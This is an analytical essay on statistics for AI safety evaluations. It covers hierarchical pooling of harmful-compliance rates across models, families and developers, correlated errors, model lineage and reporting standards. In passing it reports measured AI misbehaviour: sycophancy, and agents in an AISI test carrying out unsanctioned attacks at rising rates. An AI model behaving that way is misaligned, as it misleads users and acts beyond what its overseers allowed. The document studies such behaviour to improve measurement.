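These arguments are strongest for expensive capability tests, such as studies of whether a model helps people with a dangerous laboratory task. Results from these tests also transfer best from a stronger model to a weaker one. The arguments are weaker for rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal, which can change with every round of post-training but are cheap to measure. A developer can run the same prompts on the new version and score the responses with automated judges, so it has little excuse for reusing an old refusal rate.

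Long simulated tasks are a harder case, because they measure propensity but cost more to run and check. A developer could run a shorter test on each new version, as AISI did with ten of its 100 scenarios, for about a tenth of the cost. This would probably catch a known failure if it returned, but could easily miss a new one.

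## How can one analysis cover models, families and developers together?

In a **hierarchical analysis**, the analyst estimates from the data how much related models resemble each other. The closer the resemblance, the more each model's result counts as evidence about the others. This avoids both reusing an old model's refusal rate for a new model, which treats the two as identical, and ignoring the old rate, which treats them as unrelated.

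### One equation for every level

Suppose that an evaluator sends harmful prompts to models from several developers. Let $p_{iq}$ be the probability that model $i$ gives an unsafe answer to prompt $q$. The analyst writes its log-odds as a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p_{iq}}{1-p_{iq}}=\mu+d_{D(i)}+f_{F(i)}+m_i+c_q$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $d_{D(i)}$ is the effect of the model's developer, $f_{F(i)}$ is the effect of its family, $m_i$ is the effect specific to the model itself, and $c_q$ is the effect of the prompt. A positive effect means more unsafe answers.

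In an invented example, the overall level is −2.2 in log-odds, or a rate of 10%. If the developer adds 0.5, the family 0.3 and the model 0.6, the log-odds rise to −0.8, or 31% on a typical prompt. A prompt that most models handle badly might add another 1.5, raising the rate to 67%, while one that most models refuse might instead subtract 1.5, lowering it to 9%. Using log-odds keeps every rate between 0% and 100%, as it does for prediction intervals.

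The analyst also assumes that the effects at each level vary around zero with their own standard deviation, and estimates these standard deviations along with the effects. If developers differ widely but models from the same developer hardly differ, a result for one model is strong evidence about that developer's other models.

Prompt effects help when models have answered different prompts. If one model happened to receive the hardest prompts, the analyst can attribute part of its high rate to those prompts, as long as enough other models answered them too. But the data can't always separate the effects of model, family and developer. If a developer has only one family in the test, the developer effect and family effect always occur together, and the results depend only on their sum.

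### Three ways to use one bad result

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses percentage points and only two levels, families and models. Suppose the overall mean is 10%, family means vary around it with a standard deviation of 6 points, and models vary around their family's mean with a standard deviation of 8 points. The tests are large enough that sampling error is negligible. An evaluator tests one model from a new family and gets a rate of 30%.

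- Full pooling ignores families and puts the new family's mean at 10%, like everyone else's.
- No pooling uses only the family's own results and puts the mean at 30%.
- Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two.

With $n$ tested models that average $\bar r$, the partially pooled estimate is

$$\hat f=10+w(\bar r-10),\qquad w=\frac{6^2}{6^2+8^2/n}.$$

One model at 30% gets a weight of 0.36, so the estimate for its family is 17.2%. Four models that average 30% get a weight of 0.69, which raises the estimate to 23.8%. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for this pull towards the overall mean. It makes sense because a single model with a 30% rate probably belongs to a somewhat unsafe family and is unusually unsafe even for that family.

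The table shows how far each method's prediction for the family's next model would typically be off (the root mean square error, in points, over many such families):

| Models tested in the family | Full pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

An evaluator who tests one model and uses its rate as the family's rate would predict the next model's rate less accurately than someone who ignored the test. Partial pooling never does worse than either of these methods, but its predictions are still imprecise. Testing three more models reduces the prediction's standard deviation only from 9.3 to 8.7 points, and further tests can't reduce it below 8, because models within the family vary by that much. After four tests, the 95% range for the next model still runs from about 7% to 41%.

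Shrinkage applies to the family's mean, so a developer can't use it to explain away a solid result. The tested model's own estimate stays at 30% if there is no sampling error. It would be 29.6% with 1,000 prompts and about 24% with only 50, because chance affects small tests more.

### How many independent models are 24 models?

Related models repeat some of each other's information. In the example above, the intraclass correlation is 36/(36+64) = 0.36. For an overall mean, $n$ models in families of $k$ carry as much information as

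$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 24 models in four families of six, this **effective sample size** is about 8.6. The standard error of the overall mean is therefore 3.4 points, while an analyst who treated the models as independent would report 2.0.

Testing more models from the same four families hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 4/0.36, or about 11. Two models from each of 12 families would be worth about 17.6 independent ones. But models from the same family are better for some comparisons, such as testing whether a new training method makes models safer, because comparing two of them cancels the family's effect.

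*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) shows how badly an interval can fail when it leaves out the higher levels. The researchers simulated tests of AI agents that operate apps, with success rates based on real evaluations, and estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. When they resampled only repeated attempts at the same tasks, intervals that should have contained the true overall score 95% of the time did so only 17% of the time. An interval for a developer's average has the same defect if it is based only on the number of prompts.

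### Does a behaviour change with capability?

Claims that models become safer or less safe as they become more capable usually rest on a correlation across models. Ignoring family can make such a correlation look much stronger than it is. Suppose an evaluator measures how often models agree with a user's mistake. Four weak models from one family, with evenly spaced capability scores from 100 to 115, each agree in 30% of cases. Eight stronger models from other families, with scores from 130 to 165, each agree in 10%.

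The correlation between capability and agreement across the 12 models is −0.89, which would give a $p$ of about 0.0001 if the models were independent. But there is no correlation among the four weak models or among the eight strong ones. The whole correlation comes from the difference between one family and the rest, and that family may be unusual for reasons unrelated to capability.

An analyst can separate the two comparisons by splitting a model's capability $x_i$ into its family's average and its distance from that average:

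$$y_i=a+b_W\,(x_i-\bar x_{F(i)})+b_B\,\bar x_{F(i)}+f_{F(i)}+e_i$$

The coefficient $b_W$ compares models with their own relatives, and $b_B$ compares families with each other. In the example, $b_W$ is zero. The claim about capability would be much more convincing if both coefficients had the same sign and a similar size, although newer models in a family may also differ from older ones in their safety training.

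A similar problem affects a finding about newer generations. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, tested 18 models from six developers on 18 traits, several of them forms of sycophancy. Each model filled a blank in a short passage with one of five options, scored from 1 to 5 on the trait. Across four changes of generation, such as GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the newer model showed less of an undesirable trait in 26 of 30 comparisons (reported $p = 0.00003$).

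That figure treats the 30 comparisons as independent, but they come from only four pairs of models. The newer model did better on most traits in all four pairs, but by chance alone all four would favor the same side, newer or older, one time in eight. Bosnjakovic found no clear trend between smaller updates within a generation, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. New generations are plausibly less sycophantic, but the evidence is much weaker than the published $p$ suggests.

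### The levels that evaluators have modelled

The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES is a software package for hierarchical analyses of AI evaluations. It uses Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst first states how plausible different values are (the prior) and then updates the prior with the data. One reason to use it is that evaluators often have fewer than 20 results to work with because, as Luettgau and colleagues point out, a single task in an advanced test can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

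Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the package on three sets of capability tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical analysis estimated overall performance midway between the two rates, with an interval wide enough to include both.

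They then compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, using a hierarchical method with levels for the model, the domain and the benchmark within each domain. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark, the 95% intervals were 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, a reading benchmark, they were 75–78% and 80–83%. GPT-4o was also ahead on both in ordinary significance tests, so with a thousand or more questions per benchmark, the hierarchical method made little difference to the conclusions.

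The last demonstration used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. Models usually solved a task either every time or never. An analysis that gave each task its own success rate fitted the data better than one that didn't. Analyses of harmful requests probably also need a separate rate for each request, since Larsen found that most requests got the same label in all 20 attempts. Extra reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

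None of these analyses includes a family or a developer. Luettgau and colleagues mention families as a possible further source of variation and suggest that an analyst could base a prior on earlier results from the same family or developer. They leave it to future work to predict an untested model's capabilities from those of a related model.

One of their decision rules could be dangerous in safety testing. It treats two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A model that gave one unsafe answer in ten prompts has an interval of roughly 1% to 40%, which would contain the interval of a thoroughly tested model that gave unsafe answers 3% of the time. The rule would count the two as equally safe only because the first model was tested on so few prompts.

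*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a workshop study for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, compares hierarchical Bayesian analysis with three simpler methods: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual questions, and a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of questions. The two methods that ignored clusters gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

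Stable estimates are useful, but they can still be inaccurate. For example, a strong prior can keep an estimate stable by outweighing the data. Because the researchers offer their methods in the HiBayES package, a comparison by an independent team would be valuable.

Like that study, other recent analyses concentrate on the structure of questions and tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides an agent's results into scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples, which separates random variation between runs from differences between tasks. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) separates an agent's ability from the difficulty of each task. This method left the ranking of agents almost unchanged, but showed that standard approaches substantially underestimate uncertainty. Hierarchical analysis may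 therefore widen margins of error more than it changes rankings.

### What is known about the developer level

*Same Text, Different Numbers* comes closer to the developer level. It attributes 33.4% of the variation in language models' ratings to systematic differences between providers, 32.2% to the way particular models rate particular texts, and the rest to the texts themselves. But the provider effect in its equation is estimated once per model, so each provider seems to have supplied only one model. If so, the 33.4% combines the effects of the developer and the individual model, and the two can't be separated.

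Bosnjakovic tested three or four models from most developers, so differences between developers can be roughly separated from differences between models of one developer. On most traits, the standard deviation between developers' means was close to the average standard deviation between models of one developer. The ratio of the two ranged from 0.84 to 2.09. Some of this is due to chance, since even if developers were identical, a ratio of about 0.58 would be expected with three models each. Corrected for this, the ratios imply intraclass correlations of very roughly 0.3 to 0.8, depending on the trait. Knowing the developer may therefore help a good deal in predicting a model's sycophancy about moral questions, but much less in predicting its tendency to give false balance to weak arguments.

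The order of the developers was more consistent than you would expect from those ratios. On 14 traits where one end of the scale is a clear failing, Anthropic ranked first or second among five developers 13 times, and Meta ranked last ten times. Bosnjakovic calculates that chance would produce such agreement about six times in a million. But the calculation treats the traits as independent evidence, although largely the same models represented each developer on every trait. Meta's position also depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, without which it would move from fifth to third on two of the traits.

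Bosnjakovic recognises both problems and calls a developer's profile "a prior rather than a substitute for measurement". A hierarchical analysis would use the profile this way, as the starting estimate for a new model, and then correct it with the model's own results.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The equation at the start of this analysis gives each model an overall tendency and assumes that models fail independently on any given prompt. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that real models' errors are correlated. They examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Random choice among the wrong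 answers would give 13% and 33%.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much various features add to this agreement, in percentage points:

| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same architecture | 7.6 | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On HELM, two accurate models from different companies share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. In a smaller experiment, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and having the same developer made no significant difference.

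Random choice is too low a baseline because some wrong answers are tempting. If a question has one plausible wrong answer and two silly ones, even unrelated models that get it wrong will often choose the same answer. The differences in the table are harder to explain by tempting answers, at least for company and architecture, because every pair of models answered the same questions. But the questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the figures may not apply to refusals.

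In a safety test, an analyst can account for weaknesses shared by models in the same family by adding a term $g_{F(i),q}$ for each combination of family and prompt. A large value means the whole family fails on a prompt that other families refuse.

Shared mistakes can also explain why a judge favours related models, even if it has no preference for their style. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so the judges overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from their own company.

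### Lineages that cross companies

DeepSeek's distilled models don't fit a strict hierarchy, because they have ancestors from other companies. **Crossed effects** solve this by giving a model one effect for every group it belongs to. For a distilled model, the analyst can replace the developer and family effects with

$$u_i=d_{\text{developer}}+b_{\text{base}}+t_{\text{teacher}}+m_i.$$

If the effects are independent, the covariance between two models is the sum of the variances of the effects they share. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this gives:

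| Compared with | What they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | developer and teacher | $\sigma_d^2+\sigma_t^2$ |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | teacher and nearly the same base | about $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_t^2$ |
| A chat model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | $\sigma_b^2$ |

To estimate the developer and teacher variances separately, an evaluator would need several models like OpenR1-Distill-7B, which shares the teacher but not the developer.

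Crossed effects still treat all models with the same base as equally closely related. Linguists have the same problem. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that an effect for each language family captures only part of the resemblance between languages, because it ignores the structure inside the family. Biologists have had a solution since 1985, when Joseph Felsenstein showed how to use an evolutionary tree to correct for the dependence between related species. In the simplest version, a trait drifts at random along each branch, so the covariance between two species is proportional to the length of the history they shared before they split.

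For language models, the analyst can build the same kind of covariance matrix by describing each model as a mixture of its parents plus something new:

$$u_{\text{child}}=\sum_{p}w_p\,u_p+e$$

The weights $w_p$ allow a model to have several parents, which a simple evolutionary tree doesn't. For example, suppose the model that merges DeepSeek's 7B student with the student's own base gives the two equal weight. If the base has effect $B$ and distillation added $s$, the student's effect is $B+s$ and the merged model's is $B+s/2+e$, which includes the base's whole effect and half of what distillation added. Averaging the parents' effects is only a starting assumption, because merged models don't always behave like the average of their parents.

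The weights should also depend on the behaviour, so a single family tree can't supply one covariance matrix for every safety test. If post-training replaces most of a base model's tendency to refuse, the weight on the base might be 0.2. Two models built from that base would then share only 0.2², or 4%, of the variance between bases. For a hidden trait that survives further training, the weight could be close to one.

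With any such matrix, the effective sample size for an overall mean becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\mathbf 1^{\top}R^{-1}\mathbf 1,$$

where $R$ is the matrix of correlations between the models and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. For the 24 models in four equal families, it gives the same 8.6 as before. (It assumes that all models vary equally, and that the analyst weights them as efficiently as possible.)

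When the ancestry is unknown, an analyst could estimate $R$ from the models' outputs. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a measure of genetic distance to compare models. They had each model complete each of 128 fragments of mathematical text or code 32 times, and compared the first four characters of the completions. The resulting similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is the cosine of the angle between two lists of probabilities, so a table of these similarities is a valid correlation matrix. From 111 open and 45 closed models, they recovered most of the relationships they could check.

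Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict scores on capability benchmarks. They rightly tested each prediction on a family left out of the fit, since the scores of a model's siblings would otherwise make its own easier to predict. It is unknown whether the method can also predict safety results. Two models can continue a proof the same way but differ in whether they explain how to make a weapon. Similar outputs also don't prove common descent. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although no public record connects them. An evaluator could check the matrix by testing whether it improves predictions of harmful compliance for families left out of the fit.

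### Few developers, chosen by hand

The worked example assumed that the analyst knew how much families differ, which is nearly impossible to estimate from only four families. Even if each family's mean were known exactly, an observed standard deviation of 6 points between them would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3.4 to 22. If one model's result is 30%, its family's estimated mean is 13% at the lower end of that range and 28% at the upper end. Testing more prompts, or more models from the same families, doesn't narrow the range.

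With so few developers, the estimates depend heavily on the prior. For the comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior in which the standard deviation between models is almost certainly below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which is less than 2 percentage points near a rate of 10%. They had thousands of answers about two models to weigh against it, but an analyst who used this prior at the family level of a safety test would practically rule out the 6-point differences in the example before seeing any data, so all the families would look alike. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a prior at least opens the analyst's assumptions to criticism. The analyst should also rerun the analysis with several reasonable priors and show how much the estimates change.

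Partial pooling also assumes that the tested models resemble a random sample from their group, but evaluators usually choose models because they are popular, new or cheap to run. The Anthropic models Bosnjakovic tested include a flagship, while most of the Google models are from the smaller Flash line, so part of the gap between the two companies may reflect the choice of models. Bosnjakovic therefore limits the conclusions to the models tested. Adding size and release date to the equation would remove some of the bias, but only if the test includes enough models of each kind.

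Developers may also differ in how consistent their models are. On the test of false balance, Anthropic's three models scored between 1.40 and 1.45, while Meta's scored between 1.34 and 2.23. A single within-developer spread would fit neither company, so the analyst can estimate a separate spread for each, though three models provide very little data for this.

Shrinkage reduces the average error over many families, but does so by making exceptional ones look more ordinary. If a family's true mean is 30%, the analysis will underestimate it until several of its models have been tested. A missed danger usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a safety decision may need to rest on the upper end of the interval rather than the central estimate.

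A successor with different post-training is the hardest to predict, because it may not belong to the same population as the models before it. In AISI's test, the attack rate rose with each OpenAI release. An analysis that ignored the order of the models would pull its prediction for the next one towards the average of the earlier ones. The analyst can add a trend, but can't estimate it reliably from three models.

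Widening the prediction is safer. If each change of training method shifts a family's rate by an unpredictable amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction after four tests has a standard deviation of about 13 points instead of 8.7. That is wider than the 10 points for a model from an unknown family in the original example, so the old results would add little to a direct test of the new model.

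## What should a report state, and at which level?

The right level for reporting a safety result depends on the decision the reader has to make. A hospital choosing a chatbot, an official investigating its developer and a researcher tracing a fault may all use the same test results but need to group them differently.

### Matching the level to the decision

| Reader | Question | Level that answers it | Level that misleads |
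|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Which version should we use? | the version, with its settings and safeguards | a family or developer average |
| Regulator | Did this company act responsibly? | the company's conduct and all the models it has released | its flagship alone, or an average over its models |
| Researcher | What caused this behaviour? | lineage, using related versions that differ in one step | the name of the family or developer |
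| Forecaster | How will the next model behave? | the spread within the family and developer | the latest model's score |

A deployer needs the result for the exact configuration it will run. MLCommons grades chatbots with its AILuminate safety benchmark. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists "bare models" separately from "AI systems", which may include filters, and advises readers to consider the grade for the configuration they use. Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation earned a "Very Good" on the French test, but a company that runs the model without the moderation can't rely on that grade. A company that fine-tunes the model can't rely on it either, because MLCommons' *Technical Users* warns that further tuning can undo safety training.

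A regulator who judges a company by its models' average result lets safe models offset a dangerous one, although the safe models don't help the people it harms. It is more relevant how dangerous the worst released model was, how many people used it and what the company knew about it. Comparing companies also requires results obtained under similar conditions, which developers often don't publish. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, OpenAI reported dangerous capabilities for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported them only for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on. A ranking of the three companies based on these figures would partly reflect differences in how they report results.

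An average over a developer's models is too coarse for a researcher studying causes, because it mixes the effects of the base model, the post-training data, the teacher model and the filters. To isolate one of these effects, the researcher needs to compare two versions that differ only in that respect, such as the same weights with and without a filter, or a model before and after distillation.

A forecaster needs to know how much models have differed in the past, but often too few results exist to estimate this. In AISI's test for unsanctioned attacks, the rate rose by 6.3 and then by 22.9 points between successive OpenAI models. If the forecaster treats these changes as a random sample, the 95% prediction interval for the next one extends more than 180 points in either direction, so it includes every possible change.

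### What reporting standards record

Readers can regroup results only if the evaluator has recorded what was tested. Four existing formats do this to different degrees:

- AILuminate publishes grades for chatbots, with rules on how others may quote them.
- STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological capability tests, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts.
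- Every Eval Ever is a common file format and public database for test results, which Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, have filled with results for over 22,000 listed models.
- Model cards are the documents that developers publish with a model. McCaslin and colleagues call them the most widely adopted format.

| Format | Version | Safeguards | Base model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
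| AILuminate | yes, as part of the named system | partly | not required | not required |
| STREAM | yes | yes | not required | not required |
| Every Eval Ever | only if the model's name includes it | no separate field | no separate field | no separate field |
| Model cards | varies by developer | varies | varies | varies |

AILuminate has the strictest definition of what it tests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines a tested system as a "complete, fixed instantiation" of a chatbot, and a change to any element that affects its answers makes it a different system. But MLCommons sees only prompts and answers, so if a company changes a filter behind its interface, MLCommons may not notice that the system it graded has been replaced.

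A test date would help readers spot such outdated grades. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who quotes a grade to give the system, the language, the benchmark and its version, and the date they retrieved the grade. The retrieval date doesn't show when MLCommons ran the test. Every Eval Ever similarly requires a record's creation date but makes the test date optional.

STREAM is the most useful of the four for identifying versions. Under STREAM, a report must state which versions the developer tested, whether any of them was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. If the developer tested only other versions, the report gets full credit only if it estimates how their capabilities differ from the released model's. That is reasonable for capability tests, but a near-final version can have the same knowledge as the released one and still refuse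 less often. Anyone extending STREAM to refusal tests should therefore also require an estimate of how the versions differ in their propensity to refuse.

STREAM also requires a report to name the model behind an automated grader, partly because graders can favour models from their own family. It doesn't require the report to state the tested model's ancestry, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the grader and the tested model are related. For example, if a Qwen model graded a distilled DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the reader might see only that one company's model had graded another's.

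Batzner and colleagues kept the required fields to a minimum so that the database could include older and incomplete results. As a result, the database is large but often vague. The hosting platform is unreported or unknown for about 99% of runs. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as separate models with about 600 runs each, and neither name includes a date that would identify the version. Contributors can add safeguards and ancestry as free text, but each contributor words these entries differently, so analysts can't easily search or group by them.

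The format is still developing. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a list of comments on it from July 2026, includes a proposal to make the type of deployment a mandatory field. It also notes that the format doesn't yet support systems that combine several models. That would be a problem when reporting results for Claude Fable 5.1, which passes some conversations to an older model.

Model cards can record ancestry better than any of the other three. DeepSeek's card for its 7B student names both the base model and the teacher. But the developer decides what to disclose, and may have commercial reasons to leave the teacher out.

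Even with a complete description of the model, readers need to know how a test was run to interpret the score. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B on the same reading test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores as 82.7, 73.3 and 77.5. The scores differed mainly because each institute wrote its prompts differently. On a mathematics test, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the three teams compared their code and corrected differences in answer length limits and how the software read the answers. These were capability tests, but refusal rates can also depend on such details.

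Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. They also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so readers usually had no other party's result to check a score against.

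Reuel and colleagues solve half of the grouping problem by arranging benchmarks in levels, so that a reader can trace a claim such as "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" to one subset of one benchmark and the scoring rule behind the figure. Reports should arrange models in levels too, so that a reader can trace a claim about a developer to families, models and individual versions.

### Developer A's headline, rewritten

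A layered report covers individual versions first, then groups. For each version, it gives the test date, settings, safeguards, known ancestry, and the result with an interval. For each group, it gives the number of models tested, how the evaluator chose them, the spread of their results, and the worst member. It gives a group average only with the weights used to calculate it.

The headline "developer A's models comply with 10% of harmful requests" came from four models with rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 35%. With invented names and ancestry, and 1,000 harmful requests per model, the version layer could look like this:

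| Version | Base model | Teacher | Harmful compliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | A's own | none | 1% | 0.5–1.8% |
| A-2 | A's own | none | 2% | 1.3–3.1% |
| A-3 | A's own | undisclosed | 2% | 1.3–3.1% |
| A-4 | another company's | A-1 | 35% | 32.1–38.0% |

A note under the table would give the test date and the judge's instructions, and state that all four models ran at their default settings without external filters. The group statement could then read:

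> We tested all four models that developer A has released. Three gave unsafe help with 1% to 2% of harmful requests, and the fourth, A-4, did so with 35%. In a retest of A-4 on 1,000 new requests, the rate was 34%. The standard deviation between models is 16.7 percentage points. The average rate is 10% if every model counts equally, and 3.3% if A-4 receives 5% of harmful requests and the others share the rest equally. A-4 is the only model that A built on another company's base. Because the four models differ so much, we can't usefully predict the next model's rate from their results.

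This version contains everything in the original headline, and a deployer can also see that A-1 may be acceptable and A-4 probably isn't. A researcher can see that A-4 differs from the others in both its base and its teacher, so the table can't show which, if either, caused the high rate.

The report should also give each version's over-refusal rate. AILuminate tests only for hazardous answers. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could do well without ever giving a useful answer, although it considers such systems outliers.

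MLCommons' rules on combined scores are a useful precedent for the average. Anyone who publishes a composite of several AILuminate results must cite every score in it and describe how they combined them. Every Eval Ever has no equivalent safeguard yet. According to one comment collected by EvalEval, an overall average such as "Mean win rate" looks exactly like a single-benchmark result, so software can't reliably distinguish the two.

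### Readers who want one number

Most readers will remember no more than one figure, and a journalist can't print the whole table. Developer A's results still fit into one sentence: "Three of developer A's four models rarely help with harmful requests, but the fourth does so about a third of the time." This is longer than the original headline but much more accurate.

AILuminate shows that a simple grade can work for a single system. It gives each system an overall grade and a separate grade for each of 12 kinds of hazard. The grades depend on how often the system gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system made from two of the safest small open models. A system is graded "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is less than half the reference rate, "Fair" if it is more than 1.5 times that rate, and "Poor" if it is more than three times.

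The same approach fails for developer A as a whole. If the reference rate on this test is 5%, A-1, A-2 and A-3 would each get "Very Good" and A-4 would get "Poor". The average of 10% is twice the reference rate, so the company would get "Fair", a grade that none of its models got. If a publisher insists on one grade per company, the lowest grade among the company's models would at least describe a real product, as long as readers know that companies with more models have more chances of a low grade.

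### False alarms

Readers of a detailed table have many chances to mistake noise for a finding. Suppose an evaluator tests four versions in 12 hazard categories and compares each result with the previous version's, for a total of 48 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator should expect 2.4 false alarms even if nothing has changed, and the chance of at least one is about 91% if the comparisons are independent.

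The evaluator can reduce false alarms by retesting only the results that raised an alarm, on new prompts. If both tests use the 5% level, the expected number of false alarms falls from 2.4 to $48\times0.05^2=0.12$. But the evaluator will also miss more real changes. If a single test detects 80% of them, only 64% will show up in both tests. For severe hazards, publishing an alarm as provisional during the retest is therefore better than waiting for confirmation. Other ways to reduce false alarms are to name a few main comparisons in advance or to use partial pooling.

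Publishing only the group average would also remove most of the false alarms, but it would hide a model like A-4.

### Secret ancestors and untested versions

A developer may refuse to name a model's base or teacher because the information is commercially valuable or embarrassing. The report should then mark the field "undisclosed", as it does for A-3's teacher, because a blank could also mean that the model has no teacher or that nobody asked. If an evaluator has inferred the ancestry from the weights or outputs, the report should label it as inferred and describe the method.

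Partial disclosure can be nearly as useful as full disclosure. If a developer reveals that two of its models share a base, without naming the base, an analyst can still account for their relationship. When information is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. They had dangerous technical details in mind. The same procedure would work for trade secrets, but it can't reveal ancestors that the developer doesn't know about.

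Cost is a more serious objection, because a developer may release dozens of versions. In automated tests, however, an evaluator can split the same number of prompts among more versions and lose surprisingly little precision. A full AILuminate test uses 12,000 prompts in each language, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.25 percentage points for a system that gives unsafe answers 2% of the time. If the prompts were split evenly between ten versions, the margin for each would be about 0.8 points, small enough to notice a rise from 2% to 5%. Results for individual hazards would be much less precise, because each version would get only 100 prompts per hazard.

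MLCommons offers a demo set of 1,200 prompts but forbids anyone to publish the results. The ban makes it harder for companies to advertise flattering scores from an easy test, but also prevents them from publishing quick checks on minor versions. A developer would have to use other prompts for a public table of these checks.

Some tests, such as long simulated tasks that experts have to review, are too expensive to repeat for every version. The report should mark the other versions "not tested" and name the closest tested relative of each. Copying the relative's score into the empty row would make a prediction look like a measurement. The same rule applies even when the law exempts a version from testing, because a deployer can't infer from the exemption how that version behaves.

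### Who picks the representative?

When an evaluator can test only some of a company's models, the company has an incentive to put forward the best. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier findings that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular capability benchmarks, and warn that companies could do the same with safety tests.

A developer can benefit from choosing which variant's result to report even if all the variants are equally safe, because chance tends to exaggerate both the best and worst results. If it tests ten variants on 400 prompts each, and all have a true harmful compliance rate of 10%, the lowest measured rate will be about 7.7% on average. A new test of the chosen variant would remove this advantage.

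Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, has rules that address part of this problem. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may test several unreleased variants and receive the scores privately. If a developer then releases a variant, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. A developer that wants an early public score must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test to avoid a bad result.

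These rules help ensure that a score belongs to the named model and isn't due to luck, but they can't make that model representative of its developer's other models. Developer A could submit A-1 under the same rules, earn an accurate score of 1% and let readers assume that A-4 is similar.

For the launch of AILuminate v1.0, MLCommons worked with companies to choose one "cutting edge" and one "accessible" model from each. Covering both types prevents a company from submitting only its most expensive product, but a company that influences the choice can still avoid its worst model. Developer A, for example, could offer A-1 and A-2, which average 1.5%, whereas a random pair from its four models would include A-4 half the time.

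The evaluator should therefore choose models by a rule published before testing, such as the two most widely used models plus one picked at random. The company can still ask to add another model, as long as the report labels it as the company's choice. The evaluator should also list the models left out and why. The French AILuminate page already does this for three systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers had prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The list keeps readers from mistaking the published grades for complete results, though it doesn't show whether the omitted systems are safe.
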